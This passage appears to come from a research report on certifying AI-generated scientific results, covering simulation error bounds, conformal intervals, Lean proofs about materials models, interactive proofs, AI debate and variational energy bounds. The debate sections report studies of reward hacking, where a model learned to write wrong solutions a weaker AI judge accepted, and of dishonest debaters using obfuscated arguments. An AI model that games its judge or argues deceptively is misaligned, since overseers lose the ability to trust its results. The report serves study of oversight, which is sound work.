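Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, connects the two objections more directly. He argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding are unlikely to ask the question whose answer would help them most. As a warning, he cites Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture. He assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, but other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, and it has had less impact than one would hope. The example shows how an obscure proof can fail to help mathematicians, but it is weaker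 evidence about medicine, where a patient can benefit from a drug that nobody can explain.

Medicine has often managed without such explanations. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still do not fully know how they work. Researchers can still study a certified result, and they don't have to search for errors in the calculation. The people who chose the formal problem and designed the trial could provide some of the accountability that Hullman wants, since they can explain what each one covers even if they cannot explain the treatment.

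But doctors have had well over a century to learn when anaesthetics are dangerous. A new treatment from an AI would have no such record, so understanding its mechanism would be one of the few ways to anticipate harms the trial missed. How much an overseer needs to understand therefore depends on how much of the question the certificate covers. Nobody needs to know how a program found the greatest common divisor of 943 and 697, because the certificate covers the whole question. The cancer patient wants to know whether the treatment will help, which depends on facts about the patient's body that perhaps no formal statement includes.

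## The case for building certificates where none exist

LEDA's planarity test had no certificate until its developers, embarrassed by a wrong answer, designed one. Supporters of the third view expect certificates to be developed for much of science in the same way. A field may lack certificates only because nobody has required them, and overseers can ask AI systems to deliver an error bound, calibration data or answers to a checker's questions along with each result. Researchers have tried this with simulations, predictions, searches for new materials and arguments between AI systems, and the resulting guarantees vary widely in strength.

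### Automated checks on simulations

A language model can write a simulation that runs without an error message and produces a smooth temperature map but gets the stresses wrong by a factor of three. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) gives this example and argues that classical numerical analysis already has the tools to catch such mistakes. Most people who run simulations don't know how to apply these tools, so Yang built an AI system that applies them.

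The system has three parts. A Plan Agent turns the user's request into a specification that lists the region of space, the equations, the boundary conditions, the initial state, the quantity to compute and the acceptable error. A Judge Agent makes five checks before any code runs, including whether the units match and whether the problem has a single solution that changes only slightly when the data change slightly. An Execute Agent writes and runs the code, and the Judge examines the output for signs of error, such as a violated conservation law. The Judge can send a plan back for redesign up to three times, or reject the problem.

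The guarantee is a bound on the total error:

total error ≤ L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + L₃ε₃ + …

Here εₖ is the error that step k introduces, and the stability factor Lₖ is the most that later steps can multiply that error by. Suppose three steps introduce errors of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001. If the second step can multiply an incoming error by at most 5, and the third by at most 2, then the first error can grow tenfold, the second can double, and the third reaches the output unchanged. The total error is at most 0.010 + 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.015.

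Yang tested the system on 134 cases in 12 scientific domains. Without the Judge, 56 cases (42%) ended in a wrong answer with no warning. The checks before execution reduced this to 8, and examining the output reduced it to 2 (1.5%). The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes unaided.

The best evidence comes from 72 of these cases, which 12 outside scientists supplied from their own research. An independent coordinator collected them all before the system attempted any. The system solved 64 (89%), compared with 53% without the Judge. Of the other eight, it correctly rejected three as ill-posed, rejected two as ambiguous, ran out of memory on two and got one wrong. For an overseer, the ratio of 64 right answers to one wrong one is more useful than the 89%, because a refusal doesn't mislead anyone. Yang founded the company that develops the system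 and calls this a significant conflict of interest.

The Judge passed two wrong answers, so it is not a sound checker. Both came from problems near a bifurcation, a point where a system can go one of two ways. For example, a ruler squeezed from its ends stays straight up to a certain force and then bows to one side or the other. Near such a point, a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, so the stability factors grow without limit. If the second step in the example could multiply errors by 5,000 instead of 5, the bound would rise from 0.015 to about 10. The Judge did not detect that the two problems were near a bifurcation. Yang proposed detecting this by rerunning each simulation with slightly different inputs, but had not yet tested the idea.

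A result can also meet the bound and still be physically wrong, as happened in three of ten cases that Yang designed to provoke this failure. The bound in those cases limited a kind of average error, which can be small even when the error in one place is large. For example, a false spike of height 1 that covers one ten-thousandth of the region gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.01.

Yang also states that the bound holds only if the specification, which a language model writes, is correct. The Plan Agent wrote wrong equations for four of 20 deliberately unclear requests. The paper reports in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it caught 75%. The Judge checks for some formulation errors, such as mismatched units, but it can't tell whether a consistent set of equations describes the user's reactor, so the bound is at best a conditional certificate.

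### Intervals from past errors

Many AI predictions come from a trained model, and a checker has no equation to test them against. Conformal prediction can still give these predictions a guarantee, using the model's past errors.

Suppose an AI predicts the melting points of compounds. Chemists measure 99 compounds it was not trained on and rank its errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 12 degrees, they can report each new prediction as correct to within 12 degrees, with 90% confidence.

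This is because, if the chemists chose the new compound in the same random way as the other 99, its unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ordered list. There is a 90% probability that it takes one of the first 90 places and is therefore no larger than 12 degrees. More generally, with n past errors and a desired confidence of 1 − α, the chemists use the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

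This is a statistical certificate, and people can rely on it without knowing how the AI works. A poor predictor leads to a wide interval, but the interval is still valid.

However, the 90% is an average over compounds like those in the calibration set. Suppose nine compounds in ten contain only light elements, and the AI is always within 12 degrees for these. The rest contain heavy elements, and the AI is always further off for them. The interval then holds for 90% of compounds. If the chemists ask the AI to invent compounds with extreme properties, it might propose only compounds with heavy elements, and every interval would miss the true value. The new errors come from a different distribution than the 99 old ones, so a new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order. This is a serious limitation in AI-driven discovery, where the aim is usually to find something unlike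 what is already known.

Chemists could restore the guarantee by measuring 99 of the AI's own proposals, chosen at random, and calculating a new interval for the rest of that batch. They would have to pay for those measurements, and the new interval might be too wide to be useful.

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, try to detect unfamiliar cases without new measurements. Alongside the model that makes predictions, they train a second model to estimate how likely an input-output pair is under the distribution of the training data. The second model scores each new input together with its prediction, and a low score warns that the prediction may be wrong. In tests on simulated waves and fluid flows, humidity forecasts and brain scans, predictions with low scores tended to have large errors.

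The researchers call this score a certificate, meaning a quantity that correlates with the error. They derive an approximate inequality between the score and the error but describe it as heuristic, so a badly wrong prediction can still get a high score. They also set the warning threshold by a rule of thumb, at 1.5 standard deviations below the median score of a few training examples (32 in one experiment). The score might flag the heavy-element compounds for which the conformal interval fails, but no theorem guarantees this.

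### Formal proofs about tested materials

*Proof-Carrying Materials* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) combines testing with formal proof in a study of machine-learned interatomic potentials, models that estimate the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Materials scientists use these models to screen candidate materials because they are much faster than density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method based on quantum mechanics. But in a benchmark of 25,000 materials, the potential CHGNet missed 93% of those that DFT classes as stable.

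The method starts with a claim about where a potential is reliable, such as "CHGNet works for elements up to atomic number 83". Automated adversaries then search for materials that contradict the claim. One search made 200 queries and found failures including an error of 10.49 electronvolts (eV) per atom for a form of brass. In response, the program lowered the limit on atomic number to 70 and added limits on properties such as average atomic mass. It then wrote the narrower claim as a set of Lean proofs about 250 lines long.

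The proofs cover less than this might suggest. One of them combines two assumptions: that CHGNet is within 2.0 eV per atom of DFT, and that DFT is within 0.1 eV per atom of the true value. It follows that

|CHGNet − truth| ≤ |CHGNet − DFT| + |DFT − truth| ≤ 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1 eV per atom.

Lean confirms the deduction but takes the assumptions as axioms. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that the proofs verify "reasoning correctness, not physics". Even if both assumptions hold, the bound is too loose to show whether a material is stable, since the benchmark's margin for stability is 0.025 eV per atom.

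The first assumption may also be false for most of the materials it covers, though the proof would still be valid. In a comparison on 5,000 materials, the narrowed region contained 97 and had a precision of 7.2%. If precision here means the share of materials that pass the reliability test, only about 7 of the 97 passed, a rate barely above the 6.8% for the whole set.

The testing is more useful than the proofs. Basu and Chakraborty trained a model on the failures and used it to rank 10,000 other materials by risk, and every material in the riskiest fifth was a failure. They also simulated a search through 647 candidate thermoelectric materials, of which 488 were stable. CHGNet alone found 244 of the stable ones. Adding a second potential and 130 DFT calculations on the riskiest candidates raised this to 306. But when the 130 were chosen at random, the search still found 296, so most of the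 gain came from the extra calculations and the second potential.

The Lean proofs are conditional certificates. The tests give some evidence about the conditions but do not establish them.

### Questioning the producer

A checker can also ask questions instead of reading a finished certificate. Suppose a colour-blind man has two pens that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man holds the pens behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the pens are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is below one in a million. So 20 correct answers can convince the man that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

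In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. The proof gives a statistical certificate, and its guarantee does not depend on the prover's honesty because the verifier controls the randomness. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the subject's central theorem, IP = PSPACE, which states that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include showing that a list of 3-SAT constraints has no solution, even when a written certificate would be enormous. But the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing time, which no real AI has.

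Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that a model's accuracy is normally an average, which gives no guarantee for any particular input. They train *self-proving models*, which act as provers by answering a question and then convincing a fixed verifier that the answer is right. According to lecture slides from MIT, the verifier must guarantee that, for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can get that answer accepted with a probability above a small number δ. The model only has to produce correct, convincing answers for most inputs. If it fails on the others, the user gets no verified answer but is rarely misled. Amit and colleagues trained a model that computes greatest common divisors and proves its answers.

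Greatest common divisors already had a certificate, however. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-designed verifiers. Training a model to satisfy such a verifier can produce more certified answers, but it doesn't provide a verifier for a field that has none.

Researchers could also train the verifier. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) warns that a trained verifier may work well only on reasoning like its training examples. It also describes a stronger verifier that, on most problems, rejects every faulty chain of reasoning, but obtaining one requires additional assumptions.

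### Debate between AI systems

Standard interactive proofs require a computation with a precise mathematical definition. Chen and colleagues give the example of checking a long legal contract, which depends on human judgement at many points. Other researchers have proved that no single-prover interactive proof can work efficiently for every computation that includes such judgements.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that a second AI could argue against the first. Suppose the first AI claims that 1,024 measurements add up to a certain total, and the second disagrees. The first AI must state the total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too. The second AI picks a wrong half, and the first must split that half in the same way. After ten rounds, one measurement remains,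 and the judge looks it up. Checking ten additions and that one measurement is enough for the judge to reject the false total.

Debate can in theory settle the same large class of problems as interactive proofs, even when some steps are human judgements. But the opponent has to be able to find the part of an argument that is wrong. Chen and colleagues note that debate assumes that both AIs have the right incentives, that they are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They also mention "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

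Chen and colleagues show that a single prover can be enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning it would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements behind it were wrong. Suppose a verdict on a contract could change only if more than 10% of the judgements were false. Once the prover has committed to its answers, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has a better than 99% chance of catching a lie that changes the verdict.

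Experiments with debate have given mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. By design, about half of these judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single AI adviser, who might be arguing for either side, did not improve accuracy. In a version where several judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real gains, but guessing would score 50%, and more than four in ten individual judges were still wrong after the debate.

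AI judges did not benefit reliably. In one setting GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation from tests on programming and logic puzzles. An AI critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

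Debate may be more useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early trials without a limit it wrote at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct.

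Presentation can sway people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that it shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points when the underlying evidence stayed the same.

### What a human judge changes

Debate loses its guarantee of soundness when the judge is human and the claim is informal. In the example of the 1,024 measurements, the last step is a look-up with a definite answer that eloquence cannot change. A debate about whether a new technology is dangerous ends instead with a person's opinion, and there is no known limit on how often a skilled debater could persuade that person of a false claim. Carro and colleagues' 57.6% is an average for particular judges, topics and debaters, and a different AI might be better at defending falsehoods.

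*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives conditions for keeping the guarantee when the human verifier can make mistakes. The claim must be definitely true or false. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI answers, and there must be a known limit on how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Under these conditions, the protocol keeps the probability of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level.

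The random test for matrix products illustrates the effect of human error. Each test catches a wrong product with probability at least one half, so a wrong product passes seven perfect tests with probability at most 1 in 128, or 0.8%. If a reviewer makes a mistake in 5% of tests, that figure could rise to about 1.5%. The reviewer might also reject a correct product about 30% of the time, since the chance of completing seven tests without a mistake is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Adding more tests reduces the risk of accepting a wrong product but increases the risk of rejecting a correct one.

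Zhang and colleagues leave the limits to be set separately for each application. The limits can come from the structure of the task when the result is a matrix product or a conference timetable, but nobody knows how to derive them for a claim that a drug is safe or a theory is promising.

### Is "certificate" still the right word?

A critic could object that these projects use the word "certificate" so loosely that it means very little. Raonić and colleagues apply it to a correlation. Basu and Chakraborty use the phrase "falsifiable safety certificates" in their subtitle, but their proofs assume the physics. Yang's system issues certified error bounds, but some of its wrong answers passed. If "certified" can also mean "probably fine", readers must again decide whether to trust the producer, and those who don't notice the looser meaning may trust a weak result more than they would have without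 the label.

Supporters of the third view can reply that a weaker guarantee is useful as long as its grade is stated. A laboratory with 1,000 predictions and a valid 90% interval can plan for about 100 misses without knowing which predictions will miss. An expert can use a conditional certificate to see which assumptions to examine, and a heuristic score can help decide what to review first. Zhang and colleagues show that the strength of a guarantee can be stated precisely. Their protocol comes with one number for the risk of accepting a false claim and another for the risk of rejecting a true one.

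The reply is convincing, provided the stated grade matches the weakest step. A Lean proof adds no confidence in the assumptions it starts from, and an error bound is no more reliable than the specification behind it. Yang would have to state on the label that a language model wrote the specification, and Basu and Chakraborty would have to state on theirs that the evidence for CHGNet's accuracy comes from a few hundred tests.

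## Variational energies: what an upper bound establishes

In quantum physics, the average energy of a trial state is an upper bound on the lowest energy of the same model, which makes it a certificate that nobody had to design. But physicists usually calculate energies to find out something else, such as whether a material is magnetic or superconducting, or which of two structures is more stable, and an upper bound on an energy may not be enough to answer these questions.

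### Why a trial energy is never too low

A model's *Hamiltonian*, written H, is the mathematical object that represents its energy. States with a definite energy are called eigenstates, and their energies, from lowest to highest, are written E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on. The eigenstate with energy E₀ is the *ground state*, which a system settles into near absolute zero.

Any other state is a combination of eigenstates. Measuring its energy gives E₀ with some probability p₀, E₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The average energy of a trial state ψ is therefore

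E[ψ] = p₀E₀ + p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + …

Every energy in this sum is at least E₀, and the probabilities add up to 1, so E[ψ] ≥ E₀. Physicists call this the variational principle. They don't need to know the eigenstates to use it, because they can calculate E[ψ] directly from ψ and H.

The two-site Hubbard model from the superconductor example shows this in numbers. Its lowest energy is −0.4721 when t = 1 and U = 8. In a simple family of trial states, q is the probability of finding both electrons on the same site, and the average energy is

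8q − 4√(q(1 − q)).

The first term is the energy added when the electrons share a site, and the second is the reduction from hopping. The energy is 0 if the electrons never share a site, −0.4 when q is 0.1, and −0.4718 when q is 0.05. No value of q gives an energy below −0.4721.

A full description of 100 spins (tiny quantum magnets) takes 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰, so physicists use compressed descriptions and search for the one with the lowest energy. The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), for example, describes a chain of spins as a string of small linked arrays. Other methods use neural networks. Eisert (2023), in *A note on lower bounds to variational problems with guarantees*, points out that such methods provide no certificate of how good the approximation is. In the two-site model, −0.4 and −0.4718 are both valid upper bounds, but someone who didn't know the exact energy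 could not tell how far either was from it.

### Lower bounds

Wang, Surace and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying ground-state properties of quantum many-body systems*, explain lower bounds with three spins in a row, where neighbours prefer to point in opposite directions. The Hamiltonian has one term for each pair of neighbours:

H = σ₁·σ₂ + σ₂·σ₃.

The average of each term lies between −3 and 1. It reaches −3 when the two spins form a *singlet*, a quantum state in which they are opposed along every direction.

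The simplest trial states give each spin its own direction. Each term is then at least −1, and the arrangement up, down, up has energy −2. A better trial state puts the first two spins in a singlet and leaves the third on its own. Its energy is −3, because the first term contributes −3 and the second averages to zero.

Philip Anderson's 1951 method gives a lower bound by treating the terms separately. Neither can be below −3, so the total cannot be below −6. Reaching −6 would require the middle spin to form a singlet with both neighbours at once, which is impossible in quantum mechanics. The exact lowest energy is −4.

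The same method works for a long chain. A physicist divides it into short overlapping pieces, finds the exact lowest energy of each piece and adds up these energies. Eisert estimates that programming this takes less than an hour. Longer pieces give a better bound, but the computing time grows exponentially with their length.

*Semidefinite relaxations* give tighter lower bounds. They rely on the fact that the square of a measurable quantity never has a negative average. If H − λ equals a sum of squares, then the average energy of every state is at least λ. Anderson's bound for the three spins follows from

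H + 6 = ½(σ₁ + σ₂)² + ½(σ₂ + σ₃)².

A longer identity proves the exact value:

H + 4 = ⅙(H + 4)² + (4/3)P², where P = (1 − σ₁·σ₃)/4.

A checker multiplies out the right-hand side using the rules for spins and confirms that it equals the left. The average of H + 4 is then never negative, so no state has an energy below −4.

A computer can search for such identities by taking a chosen list of spin products and looking for the largest λ for which squares built from the list add up to H − λ. An equivalent search treats the averages of the spin products as unknowns and looks for the lowest energy at which every square built from the list has a non-negative average. Every real quantum state meets these conditions, but so do some sets of numbers that no state could produce, so the energy found can be below the true minimum but never above it. Using a longer list tightens the bound but requires a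 bigger computation.

In 2024 Wang and colleagues bounded the lowest energy of chains of up to 100 spins from above and below, to within 0.1%. A follow-up with some of the same authors, *Scalable Ground-State Certification of Quantum Spin Systems via Structured Noncommutative Polynomial Optimization* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), places the energy per spin of the 100-spin chain between −0.4432378 and −0.4432295, a gap of 0.0019%. The upper bound comes from DMRG. On square grids of up to 16 × 16 spins, the lower bound is within 0.7% of the best estimates from quantum Monte Carlo, a method based on random sampling.

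The gaps are larger, between 1.1% and 6.3%, on 10 × 10 grids where diagonal neighbours also interact. Such models are *frustrated*, meaning that no arrangement of spins satisfies every interaction. At a diagonal strength of 0.5, the lower bound is −0.5108 per spin. DMRG gives an upper bound of −0.4988 and a neural network −0.4952. An overseer can conclude that DMRG did better here without knowing anything about either method.

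These lower bounds still depend on an optimisation solver that works with rounded numbers. The 2024 paper leaves bounds in exact arithmetic to future work. In 2026 the solver had numerical trouble with some frustrated models, and the researchers dropped the conditions that seemed to cause it. Dropping conditions can only loosen a bound, so this was safe. But a sceptic would still want someone to convert the solver's output into exact fractions and check the sum of squares.

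### From the energy to other properties

Physicists can use upper and lower bounds on the energy to bound another property of the ground state. They rerun the semidefinite search to find the smallest and largest values the property could take, adding the condition that the unknown averages must give an energy between the two bounds. The property's true value must lie between these smallest and largest values.

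Wang and colleagues used this in 2024 to study correlations, which measure how far two spins tend to point the same way. In a frustrated chain of 40 spins, they certified that second neighbours switch from pointing the same way to pointing opposite ways when their interaction strength passes 0.5. On the frustrated 10 × 10 grid, which is too large for exact methods, they certified a similar change for diagonal neighbours at a strength somewhere between 0.45 and 0.6. A variational calculation alone could suggest these changes but not prove them.

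Properties that involve distant spins are harder to bound. In the ordinary square-grid model, physicists expect the spins to keep an alternating up-down pattern over any distance. To confirm this on a finite grid, they look at the correlation between the two spins that are furthest apart. The 2026 follow-up by Wang and colleagues puts this correlation between 0.014 and 0.055 on a 10 × 10 grid, so the pattern is present. The intervals for larger grids include zero, so they don't show whether the correlation is positive. They run from −0.005 to 0.061 on a 12 × 12 grid and from −0.036 to 0.066 on a 16 × 16 grid. The energy bounds on these grids are still within 0.7%.

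The researchers attribute the wide intervals to their list of spin products, which mostly involves nearby spins. They expect that a different list could narrow the intervals, so the problem may be with the current calculations rather than the method. For now, the certificates are much better at establishing the energy than the long-range order that physicists want to know about.

### A good energy from the wrong state

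A trial state can have nearly the right energy and still be very different from the ground state. The *overlap* between them is p₀, the probability that an energy measurement on the trial state gives E₀. All the other outcomes are at least E₁, so the average energy E satisfies

E ≥ p₀E₀ + (1 − p₀)E₁, which rearranges to p₀ ≥ (E₁ − E)/(E₁ − E₀).

Suppose the two lowest energies are −10 and −9, and a trial state has energy −9.985. Its overlap with the ground state is then at least 0.985/1, or 98.5%. A property that ranges from −1 to 1 could still be off by almost 0.25.

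Now suppose the second energy is −9.99 instead of −9. The trial energy of −9.985 is still within 0.15% of the true value, but it lies above E₁. The formula then gives a lower bound of −50% on the overlap, which rules nothing out because a probability can't be negative. The trial state might contain none of the ground state. For example, if the third energy is −9.98, an equal mixture of the second and third eigenstates has an average energy of −9.985.

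Wang and colleagues give the Hubbard model as a prominent real example, because it has states very close in energy to the ground state that lead to significantly different predictions for other quantities. They also report that variational studies of the frustrated square grid have sometimes reached conflicting conclusions, because several candidate states have similar energies but incompatible magnetic orders.

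Large systems make the problem worse. An error of 0.001 per site adds up to 0.1 for 100 sites. If E₁ is only 0.05 above the ground-state energy, a trial state with this error has an energy above E₁, and the overlap formula gives no information.

### Temple's inequality and a certificate from ChatGPT

A trial state can also supply a lower bound on the energy, if something is known about the second energy level. This bound also uses the *variance*, Var, which measures how widely repeated measurements of the trial state's energy would spread. It equals the average of H² minus the square of the average of H.

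Consider the product (H − E₀)(H − E₁). It is zero for the two lowest eigenstates and zero or positive for the others, because both factors are then at least zero. Its average in any trial state is therefore at least zero. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

Var ≥ (E − E₀)(E₁ − E).

If E is below E₁, dividing by E₁ − E gives Temple's inequality:

E₀ ≥ E − Var/(E₁ − E).

In the two-site Hubbard model, the trial state with q = 0.05 has energy −0.4718 and variance 0.0032, and the second-lowest energy is 0. By Temple's inequality, the lowest energy is at most 0.0068 below the trial energy. It therefore lies between −0.4786 and −0.4717, with both bounds rounded outwards.

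The user rarely knows E₁ exactly but can instead use a lower bound on E₁ that lies above E, although finding such a bound can be the hard part.

Colbrook (2026), in *Ten Digits on a Train*, describes how an AI system found one. Colbrook, a mathematician at Cambridge, had asked a colleague, Marco Marletta, for his favourite eigenvalue. Marletta chose one from the hydrogen atom, the lowest energy of a particle at distance r from a centre, with potential energy 2/r² − 1/r. The exact answer is −1/16. On a train to Leeds in May 2026, Colbrook gave ChatGPT 5.5 a modified version with no known exact solution:

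V(r) = 2/r² − 1/(r(1 + r/200)²).

He asked it to compute the lowest energy with rigorous error bounds. After about eleven minutes, it returned an enclosure, a written argument and a program to verify the result.

The trial function was the exact solution of the original problem, r²e^(−r/4), multiplied by a correction:

u(r) = r²e^(−r/4) × (1 + c₁(r/10) + c₂(r/10)² + c₃(r/10)³ + c₄(r/10)⁴).

ChatGPT first found good values for the four coefficients by ordinary approximate computation, then rounded them to exact fractions. Errors in that search could not invalidate the proof, because any coefficients give a valid trial function, and poor ones would only have widened the enclosure.

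The variance of this trial function is at most 1.7311721 × 10⁻¹⁴. For the second level, ChatGPT compared the new problem with Marletta's. The new potential is never lower than the old one at any distance, so none of its energy levels can be lower than the corresponding old level. The second level of the old problem is −1/36, or about −0.0278, so the new E₁ is at least that. The trial energy is about −0.0532, safely below it. Temple's inequality then gives

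−0.0531967615430206 ≤ E₀ ≤ −0.0531967615423394.

The verification program works in exact fractions, apart from one constant, which it encloses to about 40 decimal places. This precision matters because one integral is the difference between two numbers near 40,796 that agree to within 0.0022. That subtraction would lose about seven significant digits in ordinary rounded arithmetic.

Colbrook asked for an eigenvalue, so the enclosure fully answers his question. But ChatGPT wrote both the certificate and its checker, so he could not simply run the checker and trust the result. He checked all the certificate code line by line and reports that checking and explaining the certificate took significantly longer than producing it. The audit was worth doing, because a draft certificate for a harder resonance problem looked complete but failed it.

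### The V-score

Temple's inequality is of little use for a large Hubbard model, because the trial energy is likely to lie above E₁ and nobody has a good lower bound on E₁. The variance may still show roughly how good a trial state is, since it is zero for an exact ground state and usually shrinks as a trial state improves.

Wu, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Benchmarks for Quantum Many-Body Problems*, turned this into a number that they call the V-score:

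V-score = N × Var/(E − E∞)².

N is the number of spins or particles, and E∞ is the average energy of a random state. Dividing by (E − E∞)² makes the score independent of the units of energy, and multiplying by N makes it comparable across system sizes.

For the three spins, E∞ is zero. The arrangement up, down, up has energy −2 and variance 8, so its V-score is 3 × 8/4 = 6. The state with one singlet has energy −3 and variance 3, so its V-score is 3 × 3/9 = 1. The exact ground state scores 0. The V-score ranks the three states correctly, in the same order as their energy errors, which are 50%, 25% and 0% of the distance from E∞ to E₀.

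Wu and colleagues tested the score on a wide range of models whose ground-state energies they knew from exact or numerically exact calculations. It consistently indicated the order of magnitude of the energy error, for both conventional methods and simulated quantum circuits. They then used it to identify hard problems. Scores for one-dimensional spin chains can fall below 10⁻⁸. Scores for the two-dimensional Hubbard model are around 10⁻², which suggests that its energies are reliable to only one or two digits.

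The V-score is what this report calls a heuristic score, and Wu and colleagues call it empirical. They argue that a measure provably valid in every case is unlikely to exist, because it could be used to solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

The V-score's main weakness is that the variance is zero for every eigenstate, not just the ground state. In the earlier example with energies of −10 and −9.99, a trial state equal to the second eigenstate would have a perfect V-score and zero overlap with the ground state. Wu and colleagues confirm in their supplement that the score can underestimate the energy error by any factor. When several methods had been applied to the same model, they therefore chose the one with the lowest energy, not the lowest V-score.

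A large variance can prove that a trial state is poor, but a small one doesn't prove that it is good. If E is the trial energy, Var is its variance and E_max is the highest energy in the model, the true lowest energy is at least Var/(E_max − E) below E. The arrangement up, down, up has energy −2 and variance 8, and E_max is 2, so the lowest energy is at least 8/4 = 2 below the trial energy, which puts it at −4 or lower.

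### An AI agent that searches for lower energies

An upper bound is a useful target for an AI system because a lower trial energy is always closer to the true ground-state energy. Mantilla Calderón, Gonthier and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing ground state preparation protocols with autoresearch*, let GPT-5.4 rewrite programs that search for ground states. The agent ran each revised program, recorded the score and kept the changes that improved the score. Each experiment lasted 100 rounds, with a fixed time limit for every run.

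In one set of experiments, the program simulated a variational quantum eigensolver, an algorithm in which a quantum computer prepares the trial state. Each run had 20 seconds to find the lowest energy of one of four small molecules. The researchers deliberately started with a weak program. The agent replaced the program's circuit with a standard type from quantum chemistry, then fine-tuned it.

The energy errors fell by factors of about 300,000 to 7 trillion. For water, the error went from 1.1 hartrees (the unit of energy in quantum chemistry) to 3.5 millionths of a hartree. All four results were well within chemical accuracy, the usual standard of about 0.0016 hartrees. The weak starting point makes the factors look more impressive than they are, but the final errors do not depend on that starting point.

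The agent also improved DMRG calculations for chains of 64 spins. For one chain, the energy fell from −28.165820 to −28.175425. Both numbers are upper bounds, so we can tell that the second is closer to the exact energy without knowing the exact energy.

The third method, auxiliary-field quantum Monte Carlo, has no such guarantee. It follows a population of randomly evolving states and uses a trial state to control the noise, which introduces a bias that can push the estimated energy below the true one. Mantilla Calderón and colleagues scored each run by its average energy plus five times the spread of its samples, which they state is "not a formal upper bound". For nitrogen, the score fell from −107.466 to −107.621 hartrees. Any part of that drop could come from a better energy, less noise, or more bias, and these can't be separated using the score alone.

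The same agent, working in the same way, therefore produced results that need different amounts of checking. An overseer could accept an improvement in the eigensolver or DMRG energy without a separate comparison, provided that the agent could not alter the energy calculation. An improvement in the Monte Carlo score would need such a comparison. The researchers compared the Monte Carlo results with those from another high-accuracy method, but that method is also approximate and gives no bound.

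### Basis sets, energy differences and sampling error

The eigensolver's tiny errors were measured against the exact answer to a simplified problem. Chemists describe electrons with a limited set of mathematical functions, called a basis, and this study used a minimal one, STO-3G. The study also let only some of the electrons rearrange themselves. The agent came within 3.5 millionths of a hartree of the exact answer under those restrictions. Water's lowest energy is about −75.0 hartrees in this basis and about −76.4 for the unrestricted molecule, so the basis error is around 400,000 times larger than the error the agent was reducing.

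An upper bound computed in a limited basis also holds for the full molecule, because a state built from that basis is still a possible state of the molecule. A lower bound may not hold, since the full molecule could have an energy of −76.4 hartrees even if someone proved that no state in the small basis has an energy below −75.1. An enclosure for the restricted problem therefore gives only an upper bound for the full molecule.

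Chemists also tend to care about differences between energies, and two upper bounds do not bound a difference. Suppose the true energies are −10.05 for structure A and −10.03 for structure B, so A is more stable. Trial energies of −10.00 for A and −10.02 for B are both valid upper bounds, but they make B appear more stable. In practice, chemists can use such differences because the errors in similar calculations often partly cancel, but the variational principle doesn't guarantee this cancellation. Enclosures of the two energies can show which structure is more stable if they don't overlap.

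Random sampling also weakens the bound. Many variational calculations, including most with neural networks, estimate the average energy from samples, and the estimate can fall below the lowest energy, E₀, even though the true average cannot. If E₀ is −10 and a trial state's true average is −9.99, an estimate with a standard error of 0.02 could easily come out at −10.01.

Searching over many states makes this worse. If an AI system tries 100 equally good states and reports the lowest estimate, it will typically be about 2.5 standard errors too low. To correct this, someone can take fresh samples from the chosen state and report the new average with its uncertainty.

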